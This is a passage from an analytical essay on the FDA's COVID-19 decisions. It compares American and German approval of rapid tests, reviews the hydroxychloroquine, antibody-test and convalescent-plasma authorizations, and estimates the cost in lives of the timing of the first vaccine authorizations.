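Rinehart blames the FDA for the whole loss, which goes too far. Even if the FDA had authorized every application on the day it arrived, companies could not have supplied the country with cheap tests by June 1, 2020. Abundant tests also did not end the pandemic where governments provided them. Britain budgeted $50 billion over two years for testing and tracing, and ProPublica notes that it still went into lockdown. The tests probably saved many lives, but 117,000 is better read as the number that a very large, well-run programme might have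 saved.

### Germany sold tests first and checked them later

The FDA told companies what evidence it wanted for home tests in July 2020. It authorized the first test that people could take entirely at home on November 17, and the first antigen test sold without a prescription on December 15. Germany did not have a formal approval system until March 2021, but it soon overtook the United States. Rinehart counts the approved rapid tests in each country:

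| Date | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2021 | 2 | at least 3 |
| End of March 2021 | 6 | 7 |
| End of April 2021 | 6 | 27 |
| January 2022 | 16 | 38 |

In January 2022 a test cost about $3.90 in Germany and $16.66 in the United States.

Germany's speed let inaccurate tests onto the market. Until the government tightened the rules, a distributor could import a test from China and sell it with little more than the manufacturer's standard forms. A consultant quoted by Rinehart recalled distributors "catching everything they could". After reports of poor accuracy, the government set higher performance standards in March 2021. Only officially certified tests would now qualify for public money or count for entry to shops and restaurants. Older tests stayed on the market until their approvals ran out, so customers could still buy inaccurate ones.

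Rinehart does not estimate how many infections the bad tests let through, so his figures show that Germany was faster but not how much better off it was. The approval standards also differed in ways that a percentage doesn't reflect. European regulators let companies check their tests on people with high levels of virus, in whom antigen tests work best. FDA officials objected that laboratories don't measure those levels consistently, so companies could make their tests look more accurate than they were.

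Other American requirements are harder to defend. Roche said the FDA rejected its home test because the company had run some of the trials in Europe, although the test compared well with one already on sale in the United States. The FDA also wanted a separate study of 100 ordinary people using each test, whereas a page of instructions could be enough in Europe.

### The reviewer with free time

An FDA scientist with a background in virology, who quit in May 2021, told ProPublica that he could evaluate an application in a few days, but it would then sit with his superiors for months. "I had a lot of free time," he said. He complained that they were "neither denying the bad ones or approving the good ones".

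A shortage of reviewers alone would not easily explain his account, but the FDA was clearly overloaded. By May 2021 it had received about 6,604 emergency requests for medical devices of all kinds and had authorized 372 tests. Gibbs and Javitt, who have no reason to excuse the agency, say that it had too few trained reviewers and could not possibly have kept up. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that the median decision time rose from 29 days in April 2020 to 99 in November. Stenzel said that many applications were incomplete or contained shoddy data, and that his office gave priority to the most promising ones.

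Both accounts can be true if applications were waiting for the few people who could sign a decision. In that case, letting more officials sign would have helped a great deal, while hiring more virologists would have changed little. The reviewer also worked on only a few applications and spoke anonymously after leaving in frustration.

Fear of blame explains only half of his complaint. Officials who fear approving a bad test should be happy to reject one, because no one will hold the rejection against them. Superiors who also left bad applications undecided look overwhelmed or indecisive. However, a company can challenge a rejection, so officials who want to avoid any trouble may prefer not to decide.

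Companies that knew the system got decisions faster. Nanōmix, a small Californian company, applied in February 2021, heard nothing until June and then had 48 hours to answer a list of questions. It missed the deadline and went to the back of the line. Stenzel had previously worked for both Abbott and Quidel, the first companies to sell large numbers of home tests without a prescription, and had personally encouraged Quidel to develop a test. An anti-monopoly group asked for an investigation. Stenzel held no stock in either company and pointed out that his office had recalled other COVID-19 tests from both. Quicker decisions for experienced companies don't prove favoritism, as Carpenter showed for drugs. The FDA also openly gave priority to companies that could make tests in bulk.

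### Fifty years of doubt about patients

The FDA's caution about home tests is much older than the pandemic. In 1971 Faraday Labs began selling a home pregnancy test. The FDA recalled it in December 1972 as inaccurate but let laboratories keep using the same test. The company sued and won, partly because the judge found that no pregnancy test was completely reliable. Later research found that women at home made errors about as often as laboratories did.

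The FDA effectively banned home HIV testing kits in 1987. A company applied in 1992 to sell a kit that let people prick a finger and mail in the blood, and the FDA approved the first such kit in 1996. The agency then took from 2005 to 2012 to approve a rapid HIV test for home use, although laboratories had been using a version since 2002. The FDA estimated that the home test would prevent about 4,000 infections in its first year. In 2013 the agency sent a formal warning to the genetic testing company 23andMe, which took its test off the market for two years.

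Officials who let laboratories use a test but keep it from ordinary people evidently doubt the people more than the test. Many experts outside the FDA shared this doubt. Rochelle Walensky and David Paltiel, two of the three researchers behind the college model, warned in 2006 that a poor home HIV test could undermine confidence in HIV testing. In August 2020 the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo worried that people would base important decisions on results that were hard to interpret. Congress was not going to punish academics for a wrong approval, so fear of blame can't explain their caution. The simpler explanation is that they and the FDA had the same doubts about the public.

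The incentive explanation also fits home tests less well than drugs, because the victims of both errors are hard to see. People infected by a colleague rarely find out whether the colleague had trusted a false negative or couldn't buy a test. But journalists and politicians can easily see a test's poor accuracy. In April 2020 a House committee attacked the FDA for letting unreviewed antibody tests onto the market, and the same two officials, Shuren and Stenzel, were responsible for home tests. The criticism very probably made them more careful.

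Pressure in the other direction had a limited effect. ProPublica reports that the FDA stayed cautious through the winter while the White House and Congress grew impatient about the shortage. The FDA changed its policy on March 16, 2021, a day before Anthony Fauci told a congressional hearing that he had been calling for months to flood the country with cheap tests. The publicity may have helped, but the scientific case had also been in print since the previous autumn.

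### Nobody had promised to buy them

Shuren blamed the shortage mainly on money. He and Stenzel had recommended in their October 2020 article that the government authorize a handful of tests and have the CDC sign contracts with their manufacturers. The Trump administration spent $760 million on 150 million Abbott tests, or about $5 each, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that many of them went to schools. But neither Trump nor Biden made large, lasting purchases of tests for people to keep at home, because both expected vaccines to end the pandemic. Germany initially bought 800 million rapid tests and 200 million home tests for a programme that began in March 2021.

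The events of that spring are the best evidence for the leadership explanation. Abbott already had permission to sell its home test, so no FDA decision was holding it back. In May the CDC told Americans that vaccinated people had little need of testing, and Abbott cut production. In June Stenzel told test developers that the FDA was "doing a great job at meeting the public health need". The delta variant arrived in July, and home tests almost disappeared from shops. A standing government order would have given Abbott a reason to keep its production lines running.

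The White House committed $1 billion to home tests in the autumn and spent another $560 million on swabs, packaging and other supplies. Manufacturers could not expand production that quickly. In December, Michigan Public's *Why rapid COVID tests are in short supply in the U.S* (2021) reported that shelves were bare in many places and that Ohio and New Hampshire had run out of free home tests within hours.

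Money alone would not have lowered American prices to German levels, however. Abbott had around 75% of American retail sales, partly because the FDA had authorized so few competitors, and it charged several times what the same tests cost in Europe. Its chief executive told investors in October 2021 that he expected to cut the price to protect Abbott's market share, but only if competition made it necessary.

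## When the FDA moved too fast: hydroxychloroquine, antibody tests and convalescent plasma

In the same year that it held back coronavirus tests, the FDA allowed three other products on thin evidence and later regretted some part of each decision. It authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on March 28, 2020, and revoked the authorization on June 15. From March 16 to May 4, it let companies sell antibody tests without reviewing them. On August 23 it authorized convalescent plasma, which doctors take from the blood of recovered patients, and the next day its commissioner apologized for exaggerating how many lives the treatment saved. The simple version of the invisible graveyard argument, in which officials always fear wrongful approvals more than wrongful delays, does not predict any of these decisions.

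### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June

The FDA (2020) listed its original evidence for hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine in the memo explaining the revocation. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement compared with an unspecified group. In a French study without random assignment, the amount of virus fell more over six days in 20 treated patients than in a comparison group. None of this showed that the drugs kept people alive. FDA officials reasoned that less virus might mean a better recovery, as in other viral illnesses, and they knew the side effects from the drugs' long use against malaria. They limited the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

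In August 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published the fullest record of the pressure on the FDA, with emails, text messages and testimony from Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner. Democrats led the subcommittee (Associated Press, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), so its choice of emails and harsh language call for some caution.

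On March 16 the Fox News host Laura Ingraham promoted hydroxychloroquine on her show. Two days later Alex Azar, the health secretary, mentioned the show in an email telling Hahn to look at the drug. On March 19 President Trump stood beside Hahn at a press conference and said it could be "a game changer", and on March 21 he demanded on Twitter that it be put into use immediately. The television doctor Mehmet Oz wrote repeatedly to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, who forwarded his messages to Hahn, the last on the morning of March 28, the day the FDA issued the authorization.

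Given the timing, the pressure very likely had some effect, but the FDA had other reasons to act. Doctors were already prescribing the drug so widely that supplies were short for trials and for patients with lupus and other approved uses. Prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% in March, and doctors did not need the FDA's permission for this off-label use. The authorization mainly let hospitals draw on the federal stockpile.

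The revocation rested partly on new trials, including one of 150 hospital patients in which the drug did not clear the virus any better than ordinary care. But FDA reviewers also found a mistake in the laboratory studies they had relied on in March. Those studies had compared the drug concentration around the cells in the dish with the total amount in the lungs, much of which is held inside tissue. At the authorized dose, the amount free to act on the virus would be far too small, and a large enough dose would be toxic. The reviewers needed little new information to see this, so a slower review in March might have caught it.

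Later evidence came mostly from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a literature review, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, against 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. That difference could be chance, but patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive in that time. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, which pooled seven trials with about a month's follow-up, found an 8% higher risk of death, with a range from zero to 16%. The drug almost certainly did not help these patients and may have killed a few. The number harmed because of the authorization is unknown, since many would have received the drug anyway.

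In the best-known death from the craze, an Arizona man swallowed a form of chloroquine meant for aquarium fish. It isn't fair to blame the FDA for his death, because the agency hadn't authorized that product or any use at home.

### Blame for deaths that never happened

The pressure continued after the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, and Steven Hatfill, a doctor who volunteered for Navarro, wanted the drug authorized again, including for people outside hospital. Hatfill drafted the request and arranged for the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it, telling a doctor there never to mention his name together with the White House. Hahn later told the subcommittee that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. The FDA received the request on July 6 and refused it around August 10.

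Hatfill told Navarro that Hahn and Anthony Fauci had "allowed thousands to die" by blocking the drug, and in September he asked the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, to fire them both. This was almost exactly the invisible graveyard argument, made for a drug that did not work. In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, which tested the outpatient use that Hatfill wanted, 7 of 190 patients on the drug went to hospital or died, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care. Patients on the drug recovered about two days sooner, but they knew what they were taking, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on hospital admissions.

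Critics blame officials according to their own beliefs, which can be wrong, but the formula in the first section assumes that people blame officials only for deaths that delay caused. Suppose officials think the same imaginary drug, which prevents 1,000 deaths a month if it works and causes 250 if it doesn't, has a 2% chance of working. Its supporters put the chance at 90%, and the public takes up half of their complaints. Officials can then expect blame for 90% × 50% × 1,000 = 450 deaths a month if they refuse the drug, and for 98% × 250 = 245 if they release it. An official who cares only about avoiding blame would therefore release a drug that will almost certainly kill people.

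The FDA did not do this in August. Its officials may have cared about more than blame, or too few people may have been blaming them. Senator Ron Johnson, an ally of Hatfill, reported that nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to touch the drug "with a 100' pole".

### Antibody tests that nobody had reviewed

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection in the blood. In March 2020 FDA officials thought such tests would be useful mainly to researchers studying how far the virus had spread, and they wanted to save their few reviewers for tests that diagnose current infections. On March 16 they let companies sell antibody tests without an EUA if the company had checked the test, notified the agency and stated that the FDA had not reviewed it. Only laboratories certified for complex work could use the tests.

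Shuren and Stenzel, the FDA officials in charge of tests, expected to revisit the policy after authorizing a few tests. According to Fierce Biotech, 37 manufacturers had notified the agency within two weeks, and 164 had done so by the end of April. Some companies falsely claimed that their tests had FDA approval or could diagnose COVID-19. By early May, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, only 12 of the tests on sale had been reviewed.

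A shortage of reviewers usually causes delays, but here it led the FDA to skip review for a whole class of products instead of making them queue.

Political pressure is harder to find in this case. Shuren and Stenzel wrote afterwards that government officials had been "touting the potential usefulness of these tests for reopening the economy", as quoted by MedTech Dive. They gave this as a reason so many bad tests reached the market, but it doesn't show that anyone pressed the FDA to adopt the policy. Some observers attacked the agency as both too slow and too lax. The commentary *FDA is wrong on self-validation of COVID-19 tests* (2020), published by the trade publication BioCentury in late April, condemned the loss of six to eight weeks of testing and, in its title, the decision to let companies check their own products.

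Even a fairly accurate antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 have had COVID-19, and a test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will detect 18 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the people who test positive will never have been infected, and some may stop taking precautions because they think they are immune. Many of the tests on sale were less accurate than this. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) began checking them for the FDA against stored blood samples, and by early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorization requests for tests the NCI had checked lacked adequate performance data.

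The FDA reversed the policy after seven weeks. On May 4 it gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for an EUA or stop distributing their tests. Clearing the market took much longer. By February 2021 the agency had taken 225 tests off its public list and was blocking imports from 88 firms, but nobody has counted the people who relied on a wrong result.

Congress criticised the agency, and Shuren and Stenzel kept their jobs. In a New England Journal of Medicine article, excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), they called the policy "flawed" and said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let the tests onto the market without review.

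### Thirty-five lives in a hundred

Doctors had used convalescent plasma against other infections and considered it fairly safe. Hahn said that the FDA struggled to persuade universities to run randomised trials of it for COVID-19. Instead, in April the agency set up a programme with the Mayo Clinic that gave plasma to patients and recorded their outcomes. The programme had no untreated group, so researchers could only compare patients who received plasma with more antibodies to those who received plasma with fewer.

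The FDA was preparing to authorize plasma around the second week of August, but Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other scientists objected that the data were too weak. FDA officials decided to collect more. Trump was unhappy about the delay. According to press reports, he told Collins "you doctors are killing me" and wanted the authorization finished by August 21, the Friday before the Republican National Convention. After the FDA missed that date, he accused it on Twitter of stalling until after the election. Hahn phoned him that afternoon to say a decision was close.

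That evening Peter Marks, whose FDA center regulates blood products and vaccines, sent Hahn a new analysis. Among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and received plasma within three days of diagnosis, survival after a week was 35% better with strong plasma than with weak. The FDA issued the authorization the next morning, and the White House called a press conference.

Hahn told reporters that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19. The figure described a relative difference in deaths. If 20 of every 100 patients die on weak plasma and 13 die on strong plasma, deaths fall by 35%, but the strong plasma has saved seven people. For plasma to save 35 of 100 patients, at least 35 would have to be dying without it. Scientists protested at once, and Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without clearing it with the administration. Trump and Azar had made similar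 claims, and neither corrected them.

The mistake had causes besides pressure. BioCentury's *FDA documents shed light on chaotic COVID decision-making during Trump administration* describes emails showing that Hahn had at first misunderstood the data. Some FDA officials had supported the authorization all summer, so the White House did not impose it on unwilling scientists. The president's deadline probably affected the date of the authorization and how it was promoted more than the decision itself.

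*Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that in a British trial of 11,558 patients, 24 per cent died within 28 days whether or not they received antibody-rich plasma. Another trial soon stopped enrolling patients because plasma had become so unlikely to help. Supporters of plasma point to several smaller trials in which more patients survived with it. *Convalescent Plasma Therapy for COVID-19* argues that researchers often gave plasma too late or with too few antibodies. The second objection does not apply to RECOVERY, although early treatment could still have helped some patients.

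Because RECOVERY found no extra deaths either, the harm from the American decision was mostly wasted effort and lost knowledge. WISH-TV, an Indianapolis station, reports that dozens of hospitals planned to avoid or limit the use of plasma until proper trials were complete. British hospitals gave plasma to thousands of patients and learned from the results because they assigned it at random. American officials argued over whether to release plasma or hold it back, when they could have released it through a similar randomized trial.

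### Whether the argument can explain haste

A defender of the incentive explanation can say that blame had shifted to delay, as it had with swine flu in 1976, and that a president calling the FDA slow on Twitter made delay visible.

A critic can reply that a theory which explains caution by blame for approvals and haste by blame for delays will fit any decision. Testing it would require measuring the pressure separately from the decisions, for instance by listing dated demands from people who could fire the commissioner, and then checking whether the FDA required less evidence as the demands increased.

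The three cases allow a rough version of that test, with mixed results. The evidence of presidential pressure is strongest for plasma and for hydroxychloroquine in March, and the FDA authorized both on weak data. But the FDA loosened its rules most for antibody tests, which it did not review at all, and there the evidence of pressure is weakest. Some pressure may have gone unrecorded, since the subcommittee's report did not cover that decision, but the shortage of reviewers is enough to explain it. In August, Navarro was pushing for hydroxychloroquine as hard as anyone had in March, and the FDA refused. By then, trial results had made the chance that the drug worked too low for any careful official to authorize it. Pressure seems to matter most when the evidence is too thin to show whether a product works.

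These cases also raise doubts about whose blame matters to regulators. Trump's reported deadline for plasma was tied to a party convention, and he spoke to Collins about his own polling numbers. Patients were not demanding plasma in large numbers, as AIDS patients had demanded drugs in 1988. The leadership explanation seems to fit better here.

Those who resisted or corrected the White House faced clearer consequences than those who went along. Rick Bright ran the federal agency that formally requested the hydroxychloroquine authorization. He had objected, among other things, that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that by June the government had transferred him to the NIH and he was trying to get his job back. After Hahn apologized, the health department had the FDA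 cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised him to do so. The subcommittee said only that this was possibly retaliation. Hahn himself reassigned the FDA's new media chief, a political appointee who had urged him to stay positive about plasma.

Hahn apologised although he knew the president was already angry with him. If he had been thinking only of his job, he would have kept quiet. Daniel Carpenter's view that the FDA's power depends on the trust of several audiences explains the apology better. Hahn had lost scientists' trust in a single afternoon, and he could not regain it while defending a number they knew was wrong.

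### Did the FDA become stricter?

The clearest evidence that moving too fast made the FDA more cautious comes from the antibody tests. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) summarises an article by Shuren and Stenzel, who also decided what evidence companies needed for home tests, as a promise not to repeat the mistake. But they published the article in February 2021, so it doesn't show what they were thinking when they reviewed home tests the previous summer and autumn. The FDA also kept accepting new laboratories and manufacturers under its looser rules for diagnostic tests until November 2021, which an agency afraid of every unreviewed test would be unlikely to do.

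The FDA seems to have learned little about authorizing treatments from hydroxychloroquine. Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports that the March authorization brought harsh criticism that the FDA had put politics ahead of science. Ten weeks after revoking that authorization, and a day after the president attacked the agency on Twitter, the FDA authorized convalescent plasma without a randomized trial.

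That autumn, the FDA insisted on two months of safety data for vaccines. Hahn testified that officials had chosen that period over the summer and told manufacturers while they were still designing their trials, so the requirement may not have been a reaction to plasma.

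## Authorizing the first COVID-19 vaccines, autumn 2020

The FDA's handling of the vaccines is hard to judge because the agency moved faster than almost anyone had expected but, its critics say, weeks slower than it should have. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci told senators that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. The FDA authorized the first one, made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on December 11. By then COVID-19 was killing about 5,000 nursing-home residents a week, so even a few days' delay mattered.

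### How the trials overlapped

Moderna finalised the genetic sequence for its vaccine on January 13, 2020, and had made a first batch for trials by February 7. Companies usually finish each phase of testing before starting the next, to avoid paying for a 30,000-person trial of a product that a smaller trial would have shown to be toxic. The FDA let the vaccine makers overlap the phases. Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme of about $20 billion that began that spring, covered much of the financial risk by funding research, ordering doses in advance and helping companies start mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

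Tabarrok, usually one of the FDA's harshest critics, told the Niskanen Center that the agency "really did break the rules", and he gave particular credit to Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine center. The White House was also better prepared for vaccines than it had been for testing. In 2019 its Council of Economic Advisers had concluded that producing a pandemic vaccine faster would prevent more infections than making it more effective. The council's members included Tomas Philipson, one of the economists who had measured the benefits of user fees.

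The 1962 law was still in force, so this speed came from money and from managers who wanted it. Blame for delay may also have helped. Tabarrok remarked that every day is an emergency for people with cancer or heart disease, and that the pandemic put everyone else in the same position. In the first section's model, people blamed officials for a much larger share of the deaths from delay than before.

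| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6, 2020 | FDA guidance asks for two months of safety follow-up |
| November 3 | Presidential election |
| November 9 | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies for an EUA |
| December 2 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine |
| December 10 | The FDA's advisory committee meets |
| December 11 | The FDA issues the EUA |
| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
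| December 21 | Planned start of vaccination in most US nursing homes |

### What the two-month rule added

In its October guidance, the FDA asked companies for a median of two months' follow-up, so at least half the volunteers had to be two months past their final dose before a company applied. This made it practically impossible to have a vaccine before the election, as President Trump had hoped.

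The rule gave slow side effects time to appear, but it could do little to reveal rare ones. About 20,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. If none of 20,000 people has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 7,000. Guillain-Barré syndrome affected roughly 1 in 105,000 people who had the 1976 swine flu vaccine. At that rate, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of appearing even once in the trial, however long the researchers watched.

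Waiting added less to the evidence that the vaccine worked. *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) excerpts an Atlantic article by Brendan Borrell, which reports that Pfizer had planned to consider applying for authorization once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19. It waited until 94 had, and then another 11 days for the safety data. Suppose that only two of the first 32 cases had been in the vaccinated half of the trial. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 8 million. The other 62 cases made the estimate of efficacy more precise, but for a vaccine this effective, the first 32 could have been enough to show that it worked.

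The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing the vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. Borrell, in a passage that Hot Air (2022) reprints, replies that this assumes a delay of six to eight weeks and a rollout by the end of October. He thinks that timeline was unrealistic for a new kind of vaccine against a new disease. Pfizer's chief executive had expected hundreds of thousands of doses in October and a few million in November, but production rose more slowly. Borrell estimates that the safety rule delayed the vaccine by two to three weeks at most. He also attributes the timing to "bureaucratic caution, political calculations, and the choices made by vaccine manufacturers", so the FDA is only partly responsible for it.

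### Nine days behind Britain

Pfizer's final analysis showed 95% effectiveness and no major safety problems, according to the American Health Law Association's *COVID-19 Updates and Developments (Week of November 16)* (2020). The company applied for emergency authorization that Friday, November 20, and the FDA's outside advisers met almost three weeks later. In The Dispatch's *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die*, a Johns Hopkins scientist asked what the agency was doing during those weeks, when about 27,000 Americans would die.

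The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine later than Britain partly because its reviewers recalculate a company's results from the records of individual volunteers. They also check the manufacturing data and write a briefing for the agency's advisers, who meet in public. British regulators had been reviewing Pfizer's data in batches as the company produced them, and they consulted their advisers in private. Borrell finds it hard to imagine that the FDA could have cut more than about a week from its review, which is roughly the gap with Britain.

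But the extra checking does not explain when the committee met. Tabarrok complains that everyone knew the data were coming, so the FDA had no reason to wait for the application before scheduling the meeting. Federal rules normally require 15 days' notice of such meetings. FDA officials could have announced a provisional date in early November, before Pfizer applied, and postponed it if necessary.

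An opinion piece in the health publication STAT, listed in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* (2020), asked whether the FDA had understaffed the review. More reviewers might have finished the recalculation sooner, but they would not have shortened the notice period. Brink Lindsey thought the agency had "reverted to type" once the trials were over and the decision was its own. This fits the incentive explanation, although an official with no fear of blame might also have followed the ordinary calendar out of habit.

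The public meeting was valuable because it let Americans see the reasons for a decision, as Califano's televised meeting had in 1977. But the FDA could have held it a week or more earlier.

### Fourteen thousand lives, or forty thousand

Earlier vaccination would have saved the most lives per dose in nursing homes. By November 26, people who lived or worked in long-term care accounted for 6% of American COVID-19 cases and 40% of deaths, according to the CDC's *Evidence Table for COVID-19 Vaccines Allocation in Phase 1a*. Tabarrok and the economist Markus Bjoerkheim estimated that vaccinating residents five weeks earlier would have saved 14,000 of them. They estimated that vaccinating ten weeks earlier would have prevented about 200,000 infections and 40,000 deaths, more than a quarter of all COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes up to December 2021 (*The Birx Plan for Early Vaccination of the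 Nursing Homes*, Marginal Revolution, 2022).

A rough calculation shows what these figures depend on. Borrell gives 1.4 million residents and about 5,000 deaths a week in early December. Suppose that two-thirds of residents accept the vaccine, and that it prevents 90% of deaths among those who do. Each week of earlier vaccination then saves

5,000 × 2/3 × 90% = 3,000 lives.

Authorizing the vaccines five weeks earlier would have saved 15,000 lives, close to the published estimate of 14,000. Authorizing them ten weeks earlier would have saved 30,000, well short of 40,000. To reach 40,000 at the same death rate, about 90% of residents would have had to accept vaccination.

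The time a vaccine takes to work does not reduce these totals, because the real programme had the same lag, so giving every injection five weeks earlier would also bring protection five weeks earlier. But the lag does affect which deaths the vaccine prevents. Protection builds for a couple of weeks after the first dose, and people who die of COVID-19 usually do so some weeks after infection. Injections in mid-November would therefore have come too late for most of the people who died in early December, while injections in mid-October would have saved many of them. This may be why Tabarrok and Bjoerkheim's estimate for ten weeks is almost three times their estimate for five.

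Supply is a bigger problem for the ten-week figure. Giving 1.4 million people two doses each would take 2.8 million doses, nearly all of Pfizer's first shipment, which Darwin Research's *Our Take* (2020) put at about 3 million in December. Tabarrok says Moderna already had millions of doses "on ice", and McKnight's, a nursing-home trade publication, reported that the government had stocks of several vaccines by December. If Moderna had that many doses by mid-October, there was enough vaccine, but Pfizer alone could not have supplied it.

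Other people also wanted the first doses. In early December a CDC advisory panel voted 13 to 1 to give them to health workers and nursing-home residents, a group of about 24 million. Medical Xpress (2020) reported estimates of no more than 20 million doses each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines by the end of the year, enough for 20 million people. The CDC's evidence table cites modelling in which vaccinating a home's staff prevented more deaths there than vaccinating its residents, the only group Tabarrok's proposal covered.

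### Vaccinating before the results

Officials would also have known less on the earlier schedule. Five weeks before December 21 was November 16, a week after Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. Ten weeks before was October 12, when nobody had an efficacy result.

Deborah Birx wanted to offer residents the vaccine under compassionate use while the trials were still running. Marks told Borrell that Birx asked Fauci and Hahn to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply for such a programme. It never began, and Borrell does not make clear who stopped it. The FDA had used this route in 2013, when Princeton University students received a meningitis vaccine during an outbreak, but that vaccine was already on sale in Europe, so officials knew much more about it.

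Suppose that in mid-October officials thought the COVID-19 vaccine had a 50% chance of working. Waiting four weeks for Pfizer's result would then have led to an expected 6,000 additional deaths (4 weeks × 3,000 lives a week × 50%). Waiting would save lives on balance only if a failed vaccine could be expected to kill more than 12,000 of the roughly 930,000 nursing-home residents who took it, or about 1 in 80. The companies had already vaccinated thousands of volunteers and would have noticed a side effect that common. Nursing-home residents are much frailer than most volunteers, but the vaccine would have to be enormously more dangerous to them to reverse the result. On lives alone, Tabarrok's case for offering them the vaccine in October is strong.

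The case for vaccinating nursing home residents in October 2020, before a trial was complete, is weaker once blame is considered. At the ordinary death rate that the CDC cited in 1976 for people aged 70 to 74, about 1,400 of the 930,000 vaccinated residents would have died of other causes within two weeks of an injection. The real number would have been higher because residents are older and sicker. Three such deaths had disrupted the swine flu programme in 1976, and officials would have had to explain more than a thousand, weeks before an election. A lottery to decide which homes went first would have given them a comparison group, but the public might not have waited for the results.

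The incentive explanation fits this decision better than it fits the other vaccine decisions. People blamed the virus for the national death toll, which included the residents who died in December, but they would have blamed deaths soon after an unauthorized injection on whoever had allowed it.

### Ten days after the FDA said yes

Early vaccination also required people to give the injections. PBS describes the government's plan, announced in mid-October, for staff from the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens to visit each care home with vaccine, needles and other supplies. An October 12 start would have come before that plan was public. Homes could choose whether to take part, and each resident or a relative also had to agree.

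Even in December the programme was slow to start. Azar had expected vaccination in nursing homes within 48 hours of an authorization, and LeadingAge New York, an association of care providers, reported that he said every resident could be vaccinated by Christmas. But KFF Health News' *Vaccine Rollout To Nursing Homes Won't Start Immediately* (2020) reported that most homes would not begin until December 21, ten days after the EUA.

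At 3,000 lives a week, those ten days led to about 4,300 deaths, slightly more than the 3,900 from authorizing the vaccine nine days after Britain. Both estimates are rough but large. Critics have written far more about the FDA's nine-day delay than about the ten days that followed.

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder also estimated in January that doubling the pace of vaccination would cut COVID-19 deaths by about 23% and save 65,000 lives over three months, if nothing else changed (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). That is more than Tabarrok's estimate for moving nursing-home vaccination ten weeks earlier, but most of the gain would have required more doses and more people to give them, not a different decision by the FDA.

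### Schools, clinics and the price of waiting

Counting deaths leaves out the untested substitutes, such as school closures, that people used while they had no vaccine. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan tries to estimate their cost in dollars. He assumes that 250,000 people die during a six-month delay and that the vaccine would have saved 90% of them. He values each life at $2.1 million, a low figure that allows for the age and poor health of most victims. This puts the cost of the deaths alone at about $470 billion.

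He then adds the value of everything people gave up to stay safe, including work, schooling and medical care, which brings the total to between $0.7 trillion and $2.1 trillion, depending on how much normal life returns when a vaccine arrives. Many school districts made reopening conditional on vaccinating teachers, and a study he cites found that pupils taught fully in person avoided most of the fall in maths scores that others suffered. One in five adults had skipped or postponed treatment for a serious health problem.

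Mulligan says readers can rescale his figures for shorter delays, which gives roughly $130 billion to $390 billion for five weeks. He argues that an approval delay postpones every later stage, from manufacturing to the last injection, by the same amount. But under Operation Warp Speed, factories made doses before approval, and Borrell notes that supply took about four months to catch up with demand. An earlier EUA would have moved the first few million injections forward, but it could not have made later doses available sooner. Those first injections would have saved many lives in nursing homes but reopened few schools. The scaled figures are therefore probably too high for a delay of a few weeks, though they show how much a delay in developing or manufacturing a vaccine can cost.

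### Whether waiting bought trust

The main defence of the FDA's pace is that Americans would have refused a vaccine they thought was rushed. Daniel Carpenter made this case to Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler in April 2021. He thought the agency had stuck too rigidly to its scientific procedures on tests, but that the country had "dodged" a bullet on vaccines. After the hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma authorizations, surveys found that the share of people willing to be vaccinated had fallen by 10 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drops among the young. A vaccine authorized in September or October would have arrived when confidence was lowest, and he believed that tens of millions of people would have turned it down.

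Cowen replied that Britain had been first to authorize the Pfizer vaccine and had some of the lowest vaccine hesitancy in the world. He argued that people become less hesitant when they see that vaccinated relatives are fine. Carpenter called Britain a special case because its people trust the National Health Service. He added that, across the United States, hesitancy in surveys correlated strongly (0.6) with actual vaccination. This shows that people who told pollsters they were reluctant tended to stay unvaccinated, but not that an earlier decision would have made more people reluctant.

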